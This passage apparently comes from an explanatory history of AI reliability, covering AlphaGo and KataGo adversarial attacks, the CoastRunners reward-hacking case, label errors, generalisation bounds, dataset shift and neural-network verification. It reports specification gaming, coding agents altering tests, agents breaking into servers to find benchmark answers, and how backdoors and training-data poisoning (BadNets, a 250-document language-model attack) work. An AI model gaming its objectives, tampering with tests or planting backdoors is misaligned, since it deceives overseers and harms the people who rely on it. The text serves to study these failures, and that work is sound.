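where Q is the average result of the lines already tried through that move, P is the probability the policy network gives it, n is how often the search has tried it, and N is how often it has tried any move from that position. The second term favours moves that look promising but that the search has rarely tried. To judge a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of quickly playing the game out.

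| Year | Program | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Deep Blue (chess) | Garry Kasparov | 3.5–2.5 |
| 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, European champion | 5–0 |
| 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol | 4–1 |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Ke Jie | 3–0 |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | The version that beat Lee | 100–0 |

AlphaGo lost the fourth game against Lee after he played move 78, which AlphaGo had given him about a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. According to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, AlphaGo made its mistake on move 79, when its value network estimated its chance of winning at about 70 percent. The estimate did not fall sharply until around move 87.

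A search can overlook such a move. Suppose Q is the chance of winning, from 0 to 1, untried moves start with a Q of 0, and the best familiar move has a Q of 0.3. An untried move with P = 0.0001 scores only 0.0005√N, so the search will not try it until it has explored the position about 360,000 times.

An engineer could not repair this loss as IBM's team had repaired Deep Blue's, by adding a feature for the pattern that went wrong. DeepMind's remedy was more and better training. AlphaGo Zero, which it published in 2017, used no human games and no hand-made features, whereas AlphaGo's inputs had included some, such as the number of empty points next to each group. A single network produced both the move probabilities p and the value v. If π stands for how often the search chose each move and z for the final result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), training reduced

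(z − v)² − (π₁ ln p₁ + π₂ ln p₂ + … + πₙ ln pₙ)

plus a small penalty on large weights. Search makes the program play better than the bare network, as the programmer David Wu explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, so the network can learn by imitating the moves that the search prefers. The improved network then makes the search stronger, and the cycle repeats. After three days of this, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee.

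### The CoastRunners boat

In Go, the final result measures exactly what the designers want, but few tasks have such a good score. In December 2016, the AI company OpenAI described training a program on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players try to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would reflect success in the race.

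The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, returning each time just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, and it never finished the race. On average, it scored about 20 percent higher than human players.

The scoring alone can produce this behaviour. Suppose a boat that races hits 50 one-point targets in 100 seconds, while a boat circling in the lagoon hits three every five seconds. The circling boat scores 60 points in the same time, so reinforcement learning that works properly will produce a boat that circles. Debugging the training would have revealed no fault, and people noticed the problem by watching the boat.

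When a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend, researchers call it specification gaming or reward hacking. The problem is older than deep learning. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko wrote its own rules and rated them by how much they contributed to useful discoveries. One rule earned a high rating by listing itself as a discoverer of other valuable rules. Lenat could see what that rule did by reading it, but nobody could find a rule like "circle in the lagoon" by reading a deep network's weights.

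*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues had published six months before the boat result, organised such failures into research problems. It used an imaginary cleaning robot to illustrate five of them:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way and its reward doesn't mention vases.
- Reward hacking: its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera.
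- Scalable oversight: its owner is too busy to check every decision, such as whether a stray object is rubbish or a phone.
- Safe exploration: it tries out a wet mop on an electrical outlet.
- Distribution shift: it learned to clean offices and now works in a factory.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed experiments on each of its problems that researchers could run with existing systems. For reward hacking, it suggested capping the reward, combining several different measures, and planting a deliberate loophole that alerts the engineers if the program uses it. In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind followed with a set of small test worlds that each had two scores. The program trained on one score, and the researchers used a second, hidden score to measure what they really wanted. Specification gaming shows up as a gap between the two, but somebody still has to know what the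 first score leaves out in order to build the second.

Ten years later, AI agents that write software and carry out office tasks still game their objectives, for example by altering the tests that check their code. This can cause damage well beyond the task. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 were looking for answers to a benchmark.

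### A weak player that beats KataGo

A program can have exactly the right objective and still fail badly. Average-case performance is how well a system does on typical inputs, and worst-case performance is how well it does on the inputs it handles worst. Go programs seemed likely to do well on both measures, because training against a strong opponent should expose a program's weaknesses.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this on KataGo, an open-source program by Wu that learns much as AlphaGo Zero did. They froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat it. The adversary started from random weights and could make only legal moves. It used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to that network's weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to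 stronger ones as it began to win.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. The researchers blocked this attack with a hand-written rule that let KataGo pass only when passing could not change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They trained another adversary against the patched program.

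The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. It won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. More search lowered the adversary's win rate, but it still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware. Because the sample is small, the true win rate could be lower, but Hoeffding's bound puts it above 52 percent.

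KataGo's estimates gave even less warning than AlphaGo's had against Lee. Its estimated chance of winning was over 99 percent for most of a typical game and often fell only one move before the capture.

Yet human amateurs easily beat the adversary, which had found a specific weakness in KataGo without learning to play Go well. The three players therefore beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Only an idealised form of self-play converges to an unbeatable strategy. In practice, KataGo trained mostly against opponents that played like it and shared its weaknesses.

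People could use the attack too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. The researcher won even after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, an advantage that a human professional would almost never lose with. In ordinary play, advanced Go programs are far stronger than people. In July 2026 South Korea's leading player, Shin Jin-seo, became the first human to win a series against one, according to PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. Shin started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, as 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reported.

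Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for years without exploiting this fault. Even many ordinary games were poor evidence of how it would play against an opponent who made deliberately strange moves. Accuracy on held-out photographs was similarly poor evidence of how an image classifier would handle adversarial examples.

### Three defences and how they failed

Wu responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games from hand-made positions with circular groups. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 percent of games against the improved program with a slightly different version of the same trick.

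Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was Wu's approach, with more than twice as much of the same training. For the second, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, with 18 percent of the defender's training games played against the latest adversary. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which any part of the board can directly influence any other. Wu and others had suspected that convolutional layers, which process small patches of the board, made the network evaluate large rings by their local appearance.

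| Defence | Attack | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's wins (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, to December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91 |
| Hand-made positions, to May 2024 | Circular group | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds | Circular group, new adversary | 512 | 81 |
| Nine rounds | Circular group, same adversary | 4,096 | 4 |
| Nine rounds | Circular group, ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42 |
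| Vision transformer | Circular group | 65,536 | 78 |

The 91 percent came from a new kind of attack. KataGo gave away two stones in a position where it would then need to capture one back. The adversary had arranged the stones so that the recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which Go forbids. KataGo's network had the information needed to avoid this mistake, because its inputs include which moves are illegal. Training this adversary took 6 percent as much computing power as training KataGo.

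The nine rounds produced a defender that usually beat every adversary it had trained against. A new adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions, beat it 81 percent of the time with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power. The defence had some effect, because this adversary won only 4 percent of games once the defender searched 4,096 positions. The ninth-round adversary kept winning when the defender searched far more positions, but training it took 26 percent of the defender's computing power.

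Convolution cannot be the only cause of the weakness, because a transformer also has it. Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer entirely on its own games, and with enough search it played at about the level of top humans. It still lost 2.5 percent of games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it, and 78 percent after that adversary adapted to it.

### Why the defences failed

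Wu begins the explanation in the Go Magic interview with how players judge whether a group is safe. A group can't be captured if it has two separate internal spaces, called eyes. A common shortcut for recognising a false eye is to check the four corner points around it. If the opponent holds at least two, the eye is probably false. The shortcut can fail in a group that loops back on itself, because stones that look disconnected near the eye may be connected around the loop. Human beginners make this mistake too, but they usually understand the exception after a few examples.

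Wu thinks that a network relies on patterns like this one because they are right in nearly all self-play games, where rings are rare. Adding rings to the training data corrects the network's errors on the kinds of ring added. But rings vary in size, in the stones inside them and in how many empty points each group has left. These variations combine into far more cases than anyone can supply, and the adversary needs only one that the defender misjudges.

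The computing power needed to generate attacks made this worse. In the nine-round experiment, the attacker used 18 times as much as the defender, so the defender saw few kinds of attack. Tseng and colleagues think it could help to generate varied attacks faster, or to train against a population of different players instead of copies of one. Neither idea has yet produced a Go program that reliably resists new attacks.

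Other changes have helped without solving the problem. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. Tseng and colleagues note that it misjudges fewer circular positions but remains vulnerable. Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he calls the underlying research problem unsolved. In August 2026 KataGo began using transformer networks for its self-play because they are stronger and more efficient. Given the 78 percent result, that change alone is unlikely to protect KataGo from circular attacks.

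Exact proof is possible for small parts of the board. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined programs that prove whether a group can survive whatever the opponent does. The better of two programs solved 83 of 106 textbook problems within five minutes each, and for two problems the programs found answers that differed from the book's. Such proofs could expose a network's mistakes in local fights, but proving a whole game this way would take far too long.

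### Whether Go is a fair guide

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should have been an easy case for robustness. The programs are far better than any human, an opponent can make only a limited number of moves, the rules are exact, and training is already a contest. If robustness fails in Go, they expect it to be harder to achieve in open-ended uses.

That inference has gaps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. A single misjudged group can decide a game, whereas many other systems can recover from one mistake. The adversaries also trained for millions of moves against a frozen copy of their target. A company that keeps its model private can limit suspicious queries and update the model during an attack, although the human expert's success shows that an attack developed on an open program can work on others.

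Some evidence from outside game playing follows the same pattern. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is about a network that finds errors in quantum computers. Adversarial training cut one attacker's success rate from 91.2 to 16.2 percent, but a new attacker trained against the improved network found a different weak point.

Results for language models are more encouraging. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), researchers trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other, then tested the defender with three established attack methods. The success rates of the two methods that write readable prompts fell from 45.0 and 48.8 percent against the original model to 7.2 and 10.0 percent against the trained defender. The rate for the third, which can produce unreadable strings of characters,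 fell from 61.6 to 25.3 percent. The researchers had mainly aimed to defend against readable prompts, so the defence was again strongest against the kind of attack it had trained on.

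## Training data as the specification, from 2016

In a game, a program can learn to increase its score, but most tasks have no score. Nobody can write a formula that rewards a program for recognising pneumonia, so engineers collect chest X-rays together with doctors' findings and train a network to reproduce the findings. This collection is also the only detailed specification of what the network should do.

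### The dataset as source code

Andrej Karpathy, who then led AI work at Tesla, described this change in the essay *Software 2.0* (2017). In ordinary software, a programmer writes instructions, called source code, and a compiler turns them into a program a computer can run. In Software 2.0, the source code is the dataset plus a rough outline of the network, and training compiles both into the network's weights. Most of the programming then consists of collecting, cleaning and labelling examples. When the network fails on a rare case, engineers add more examples of that case.

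Some checks become easier. A typical network does the same amount of arithmetic for every input, so it can't get stuck in an endless loop or gradually use up the computer's memory, as ordinary programs sometimes do. Karpathy also named two drawbacks. People would often have to choose between a 90 percent accurate model they understand and a 99 percent accurate one they don't, and networks can "silently fail" by learning biases from their training data.

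If the dataset is the specification, any situation missing from the data is also missing from the specification. ONCOCIN's checker could find a missing rule because its table had a row for every combination of conditions. A folder of photographs has no such table, so if it contains no snow-covered stop signs, nothing in it marks the omission. A network trained on those photographs will still give an answer when shown such a sign. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, a survey by Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), describes formal specifications as generally infeasible for learned models. It describes specifying the training data and the situations it must cover as a partial substitute.

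Mistakes in the data are also mistakes in the specification. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. A program flagged labels that conflicted with a trained model's predictions, and five online workers checked each flagged item. In the two largest datasets, they checked only a sample of the flagged items. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

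For ImageNet, the program flagged 5,440 of 50,000 images, and the workers rejected the labels of 2,916, or 5.8 percent of the total. About half of those had a clearly better label. The rest showed both of the suggested categories or neither, or the workers could not agree on them. Across the ten datasets, the average was at least 3.3 percent, and the true figure may be higher because nobody checked the labels the program had not flagged.

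Correcting the labels did not change the models' ranking. But on the mislabelled images, larger networks predicted the wrong label more often than smaller networks did, and the corrected label less often. They had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes, which raised their test scores. With somewhat more mislabelled images in the test set, the small network ResNet-18 would have outscored the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, while ResNet-50 would still have scored higher on the original ones.

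### Networks that memorise random labels

Even a dataset without mistakes does not determine what a network will do with new inputs. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed this with an experiment that replaced the label of every one of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs with one of the ten categories at random. These labels have no relation to the pictures, so a network can get them right only by memorising them. The researchers expected training to stall or slow down sharply.

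| Network | Training labels | Accuracy on training images (percent) | Accuracy on test images (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | True | 100.0 | 85.8 |
| Small Inception | Random | 100.0 | 9.8 |
| Small AlexNet | True | 100.0 | 76.1 |
| Small AlexNet | Random | 99.8 | 9.9 |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, with the same settings and only slightly more training. On new images they did no better than guessing. They also memorised labels for images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger network learned 95.2 percent of more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

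Engineers had credited methods such as dropout with preventing memorisation. These methods did improve accuracy on new photographs, but the ImageNet network still learned about 90 percent of the random labels when it used them. Networks trained on true labels without these methods still did well on new photographs, so the methods could not be the main reason that networks generalise.

### Why the older guarantees failed

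Before deep learning, theory offered a guarantee about a model's performance on new data without requiring a test set. If a learning method can choose only from a limited collection of models, a model that fits enough training data will probably also do well on new data from the same source.

The simplest version extends Hoeffding's bound, which covers one fixed model. If training on n examples chooses among M possible models, multiplying the bound by M covers them all. With 95 percent confidence, the margin is then

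t = √((ln M + ln 40) / 2n)

The term ln M measures capacity, meaning how many different models the method could have produced. The Spambase filter has 58 parameters. If the computer stores each in 32 bits, there are 2¹⁸⁵⁶ possible filters, and with 4,601 training emails t is 0.37. The filter's error on new mail is therefore at most 37 percentage points above its error in training, which is a crude but meaningful limit. Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network had 1,649,402 parameters. With 50,000 training images, t is 19.1, which limits the error rate only to about 1,900 percent. Theorists call such a bound vacuous because an error rate can never exceed 100 percent.

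More refined theories ignore the number of parameters and ask how well a collection of models can fit noise. Suppose each model h gives an output of +1 or −1. Assign each training example a random value σ, also +1 or −1, and find the model that matches these values best. The Rademacher complexity is the average, over many random assignments, of

max over h of (σ₁h(x₁) + σ₂h(x₂) + … + σₙh(xₙ)) / n

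Rademacher complexity is close to 0 if no model in the class can fit noise and equals 1 if some model can fit any labels at all. The random-label experiment measures this almost directly, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that it must be about 1 for their networks. A bound on test error that adds this quantity to the training error therefore gives no information.

A better measure of capacity would not have produced a useful guarantee. The small Inception network had the same capacity whether it trained on true or random labels, and it reached zero training error both times. Its error on new images was 14 percent after training on true labels and 90 percent after training on random ones. A guarantee that depends only on capacity and training error must give the same limit in both cases, so that limit cannot be lower than 90 percent.

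A held-out test still works because nobody uses it to choose the model. Training leaves a single network to test, so M is 1 and the capacity term vanishes, however many networks training could have produced. In the experiment, the test images gave an accurate result each time, including the 10 percent accuracy of networks that had only memorised their training data. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, show that the complexity penalty also disappears for language models when the test data played no part in choosing the model.

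### What later theory has restored

Newer guarantees do not treat all possible models alike. Before seeing any data, the theorist fixes a code for describing models, and a model that needs C bits pays a penalty based on its own C. With 95 percent confidence,

true error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln 20) / 2n)

If a network trained on 50,000 images can be compressed to 8,000 bits (1,000 bytes), the margin is 24 points. A network that has memorised random labels can't be compressed that far, because recording 50,000 random labels from ten categories takes about 166,000 bits. At that size the margin is 107 points and the bound is vacuous, as it should be. Unlike capacity, compressed size can therefore distinguish a network that has learned something from one that has only memorised.

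Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, pointed out that bounds of this kind are decades old, and concluded that deep learning had never required rethinking generalisation. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method, can also fit noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still do reasonably well on new images.

The philosophers Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, think that explanations of why networks generalise are still incomplete. Many attribute generalisation to training's tendency to produce "simple" networks, but they call a property such as small weights "simplicity" without a theorem that connects it to accuracy on new data. The compression bound is a theorem, but it holds for any code fixed in advance, so it does not prove that short descriptions are special. It also doesn't explain why training on real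 photographs produces networks that compress well.

For years the bounds were too loose to use. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, compared their own results with earlier ones:

| Year | Images | What the guarantee covers | Measured error (percent) | Guaranteed maximum (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | MNIST digits | Network with random noise in its weights | 2.5 | 17 |
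| 2021 | MNIST digits | Network with random noise in its weights | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 2026 | CIFAR-10 | Unmodified network | 4.3 | 12.4 |
| 2026 | CIFAR-100 | Unmodified network | 19.4 | 44.6 |

The third column matters because many guarantees cover only an altered copy of the network. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) gives the example of a bound for the language model Llama 2 that applies to a version with its weights rounded to two bits each and may not hold for the original.

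Göring and colleagues avoid this by leaving out one fifth of the training images at a time and training a network on the rest. They classify each omitted image by its nearest neighbours in the network's last hidden layer. They then measure how often the neighbours are wrong, how often they disagree with that network, and how often that network disagrees with one trained on all the images. The guarantee is the sum of upper limits on these three rates. This is close to an indirect held-out test, and an ordinary held-out test gives a tighter guarantee. In an ordinary test, an error of 4.3 percent on 10,000 fresh images guarantees a maximum error of about 5.7 percent. The indirect method is more useful for diagnosis because the three rates show whether the fault lies in the learned features, the final layer or unstable training.

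Theory also now applies to language models to some extent. Earlier bounds required compressing a model more than a hundredfold, which severely damaged its performance. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) derived bounds for models of up to 12 billion parameters that get tighter as the models and their training data grow together. In a typical case, a model with an average loss of 2 per piece of text has a bound of about 3.8, compared with a loss of 11 for guessing. Zhu and colleagues studied models that had trained further on problems with checkable answers. They compressed the changes from this extra training by a factor of nearly 15,000 on average, and could then guarantee accuracy within 6 to 11 percentage points of the measured figure.

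Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, proposed using such bounds in the hazard calculations that safety engineers already make for hardware. They added that the training data must match the conditions in which the system will operate. All of these bounds, like the held-out test, depend on this match, which researchers have found surprisingly hard to achieve.

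### A second test set for ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested the condition in about the most favourable case possible. They built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure, taking photographs from the same website and a similar period and giving online workers the same instructions. At least ten workers saw each photograph. The researchers then chose 10,000 photographs that workers had matched to their categories about as often as they matched the original ones. Ideally, every model's accuracy would have stayed the same, give or take about 1 point for chance.

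| Model | Accuracy on original images (percent) | Accuracy on new images (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| PNASNet, the best network tested | 82.9 | 72.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 |
| Fisher vectors, with hand-designed features | 35.1 | 24.1 |

The newest networks lost slightly less accuracy on the new test set than older ones did. Each additional point of accuracy on the old images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. If researchers had tuned their networks to the old test set over years of use, the newest networks, which had the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most. Years of competition on one test set had therefore produced real progress, even though the accuracy figures did not carry over to new images.

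Learned features were not to blame either, because the older method lost 11 points as well. (Recht and colleagues' version of it was weaker than the best one from 2012.)

How the researchers picked photographs had a large effect on accuracy. They built three test sets of correctly labelled photographs from the same pool. On the set where workers had matched photographs to their labels 73 percent of the time on average, accuracy fell by 11.8 points. At 85 percent it fell by 3.2 points, and at 93 percent it rose by 2.1. That range is about as wide as the gap between the best and worst networks since AlexNet.

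*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) then traced much of the main drop to a flaw in the matching. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable a photograph is. The new photographs came from a pool with many unclear pictures, so one that nine out of ten workers accepted was often an unclear picture that had scored well by chance. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each image, the average acceptance rate was 85.2 percent for the original photographs and 80.7 percent for the new ones. After they corrected for this bias, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

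Part of the drop in accuracy is probably real, since in Shankar and colleagues' comparison the networks scored lower on the new photographs while people did almost as well as before. Still, the photographs differed in a way that experienced researchers had tried to prevent and at first did not notice, and this difference changed accuracy by several points.

### The pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

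The differences are larger in ordinary use. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, which used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and Indiana University's network. They trained neural networks on X-rays from one or two of the institutions, then tested them on new patients from the same places and from elsewhere.

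The AUC of a pneumonia detector is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A network trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new patients from those two institutions, but only 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2 percent of the NIH images. Knowing only which institution an X-ray came from was therefore enough to predict pneumonia fairly well, with an AUC of 0.861. One network correctly identified the source of 99.95 percent of the NIH images and 99.98 percent of the Mount Sinai images. Possible clues included the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the image.

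To test whether this shortcut caused the drop, Zech and colleagues selected training images so that both institutions had the same rate of pneumonia. The resulting network did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from those two institutions. When they made the rate ten times higher at one institution than at the other, the network scored higher on images from the two institutions but not on those from Indiana.

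A held-out test on patients from the two training institutions can't reveal this fault, because recognising the hospital does improve predictions there. Consistent with Hoeffding's bound, the test score was accurate for new patients from those institutions in the same proportions. Engineers had met the same problem with the word "george" in the spam filter, but they could find that word in a list of 57 features and remove it, whereas the pneumonia network had no "hospital" feature to remove.

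### An average that hid a group

A test can also mislead when its data come from the intended users, if it reports only the average. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. Two existing collections of test faces were 79.6 and 86.2 percent lighter-skinned. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced collection from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and divided them by skin type using a dermatologists' scale.

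| Error (percent) | All faces | Lighter-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 20.8 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 0.8 | 9.8 | 0.7 | 34.5 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 0.3 | 7.1 | 12.0 | 34.7 |

Dividing the faces by sex alone or by skin type alone would have understated the problem. Face++, a Chinese product, made almost no errors on darker-skinned men but misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women.

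The mix of faces in a test set can hide such a difference almost completely. Suppose that 86.2 percent of the faces are lighter-skinned, and that women make up half of both the lighter-skinned and the darker-skinned group. IBM's program would then have an average error of 6.4 percent instead of 12.1, even though its error rate for each group of women and men would be the same as before.

Once the study had measured errors on darker-skinned women separately, all three companies were able to reduce them. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the companies' programs in August 2018, error rates for this group had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points.

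### Equal scores, different behaviour

The pneumonia network could have learned to examine lungs instead of recognising hospitals. In a simplified case, suppose every X-ray has two measurements, a for a shadow on the lung and b for a hospital marker, and that both equal 1 for every patient with pneumonia and 0 for everyone else. A classifier computes

score = w₁a + w₂b

and reports pneumonia if the score is above 0.5. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give a perfect score on the training data and on any held-out data from the same source. At a new hospital where b is always 0, the first still finds every case and the second finds none. The data don't determine which one training will produce, so it may depend on the random weights at the start.

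In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google named this problem underspecification and showed that it affects real networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random choices made during training. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test photographs but differed much more on some kinds of altered pictures, such as pixelated ones. Networks trained to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina also had similar test scores but diverged on pictures from a type of camera not in the training data.

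Engineers can test one copy of an ordinary program and rely on the result for every other copy. The same is true of identical copies of a trained network, but the result may not hold after a company retrains the network. Retraining with the same code and data produces a different network, which may rely on different patterns even if its test score is unchanged.

### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

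If examples are source code, anyone who can add examples can change the program. In *BadNets* (2017), Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg of New York University demonstrated this by training a network to recognise American traffic signs on data that included some signs with a small sticker and a false label. The network read ordinary signs about as well as a network trained on clean data, but it misread more than 90 percent of stop signs with the sticker as speed limit signs. Researchers call such a hidden response to a trigger a backdoor. The backdoor partly survived when the team retrained the network on Swedish signs.

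Testing on held-out data does not reveal a backdoor unless the data happens to contain the trigger, which the attacker chooses. Reading the model's weights does not help much either.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents added to the training data could teach a language model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. This number was enough for every model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make attacks harder as datasets grew. Gibberish is fairly harmless, and the experiment did not settle whether so few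 documents could teach more dangerous behaviour or affect much larger models.

The natural defence against poisoned data is to screen it. In *BadNets*, a person could have caught the false labels by comparing each one with its picture. People can check a few thousand traffic signs that way, but not all the text used to train a large language model, so a program has to do most of the screening. That program may miss a form of poisoning its designers did not expect.

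### Documentation, separate tests and monitoring

One response was to document datasets. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, as electronic components do, explaining who collected the data and how, who labelled them, which people the data cover and what uses they suit. A year later Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, including Gebru, proposed model cards, which describe a trained model's intended uses and report its accuracy separately for different groups.

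Documentation takes little effort and would have exposed some of these problems. A careful reader who saw a table listing pneumonia rates of 34.2 percent at one hospital and 1.2 percent at another could have acted on the difference before training began. But documentation covers only what someone thought to record. Recht and colleagues followed ImageNet's documentation closely and still ended up with harder photographs, and an attacker who plants a backdoor will not disclose it in the datasheet.

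Testing each group separately gives stronger evidence but needs more data. Buolamwini and Gebru's test set included about 270 darker-skinned women, so Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of error of about 8 points. That was narrow enough to distinguish an error rate of 34.7 percent from one of 0.3 percent, but too wide to detect a difference of 5 points. The number of groups also grows quickly as characteristics are combined. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 groups, and testing 1,000 people from each would take about a million people. In practice, evaluators have to choose in advance which groups to compare, and the test can't reveal differences between any others.

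Testing by site means keeping whole hospitals out of training, as Zech and colleagues did with Indiana. This catches shortcuts that work only at the training hospitals. But when estimating how well a network will do at a new hospital, each test hospital counts as one example, however many patients it has. With three hospitals chosen at random, Hoeffding's margin for the average accuracy across all hospitals is 78 percentage points. A good result at a few new sites is encouraging, but it offers a far weaker guarantee than one might expect from thousands of X-rays.

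Since no test covers every future site, engineers also monitor systems in use. Kaindl and Kramer suggest defining the conditions in which a model is competent and withholding its answers outside them. Those conditions are hard to recognise. A network's confidence is a poor guide, as Mohseni and colleagues note and adversarial examples had already shown. A monitor can compare new inputs with the training data and raise an alarm if, for example, the pictures suddenly come from a different camera. But the pictures alone don't show whether the network's answers are still right. To check, a hospital needs later diagnoses from doctors. These may take weeks, during which the network may misread many more X-rays.

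## Proof and test coverage for neural networks, from 2017

Monitoring catches a network's mistakes only after the network has begun to make them, which is too late for a system that keeps aircraft apart. Engineers had two stronger methods for ordinary safety-critical software. They could prove that a program met its specification, or measure how much of the program their tests exercised. In 2017 researchers published versions of both methods for deep networks.

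### Proofs about a collision-avoidance system

ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft whether to turn to avoid another aircraft. An early design looked up the advice in a table that took more than two gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in under three megabytes. Each network takes as input the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options (no turn, a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn), and the system advises the one with the lowest score.

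Engineers had tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But distances and speeds vary continuously, so a network could still give bad advice somewhere between two tested situations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, described a program that can prove a statement about every input in a region at once. One of their statements concerns another aircraft that is straight ahead and approaching:

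- The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
- The other aircraft's direction is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and it is flying almost exactly toward the first.
- The speeds are at least 980 and 960 feet per second.

For every such input, "no turn" must not have the lowest score. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the statement applied, in a total of just under eight hours. The region of inputs is narrow, since aircraft at those speeds would cover the distance between them in less than a second. The proof also covers only the advice, not whether an aircraft that follows it avoids the collision.

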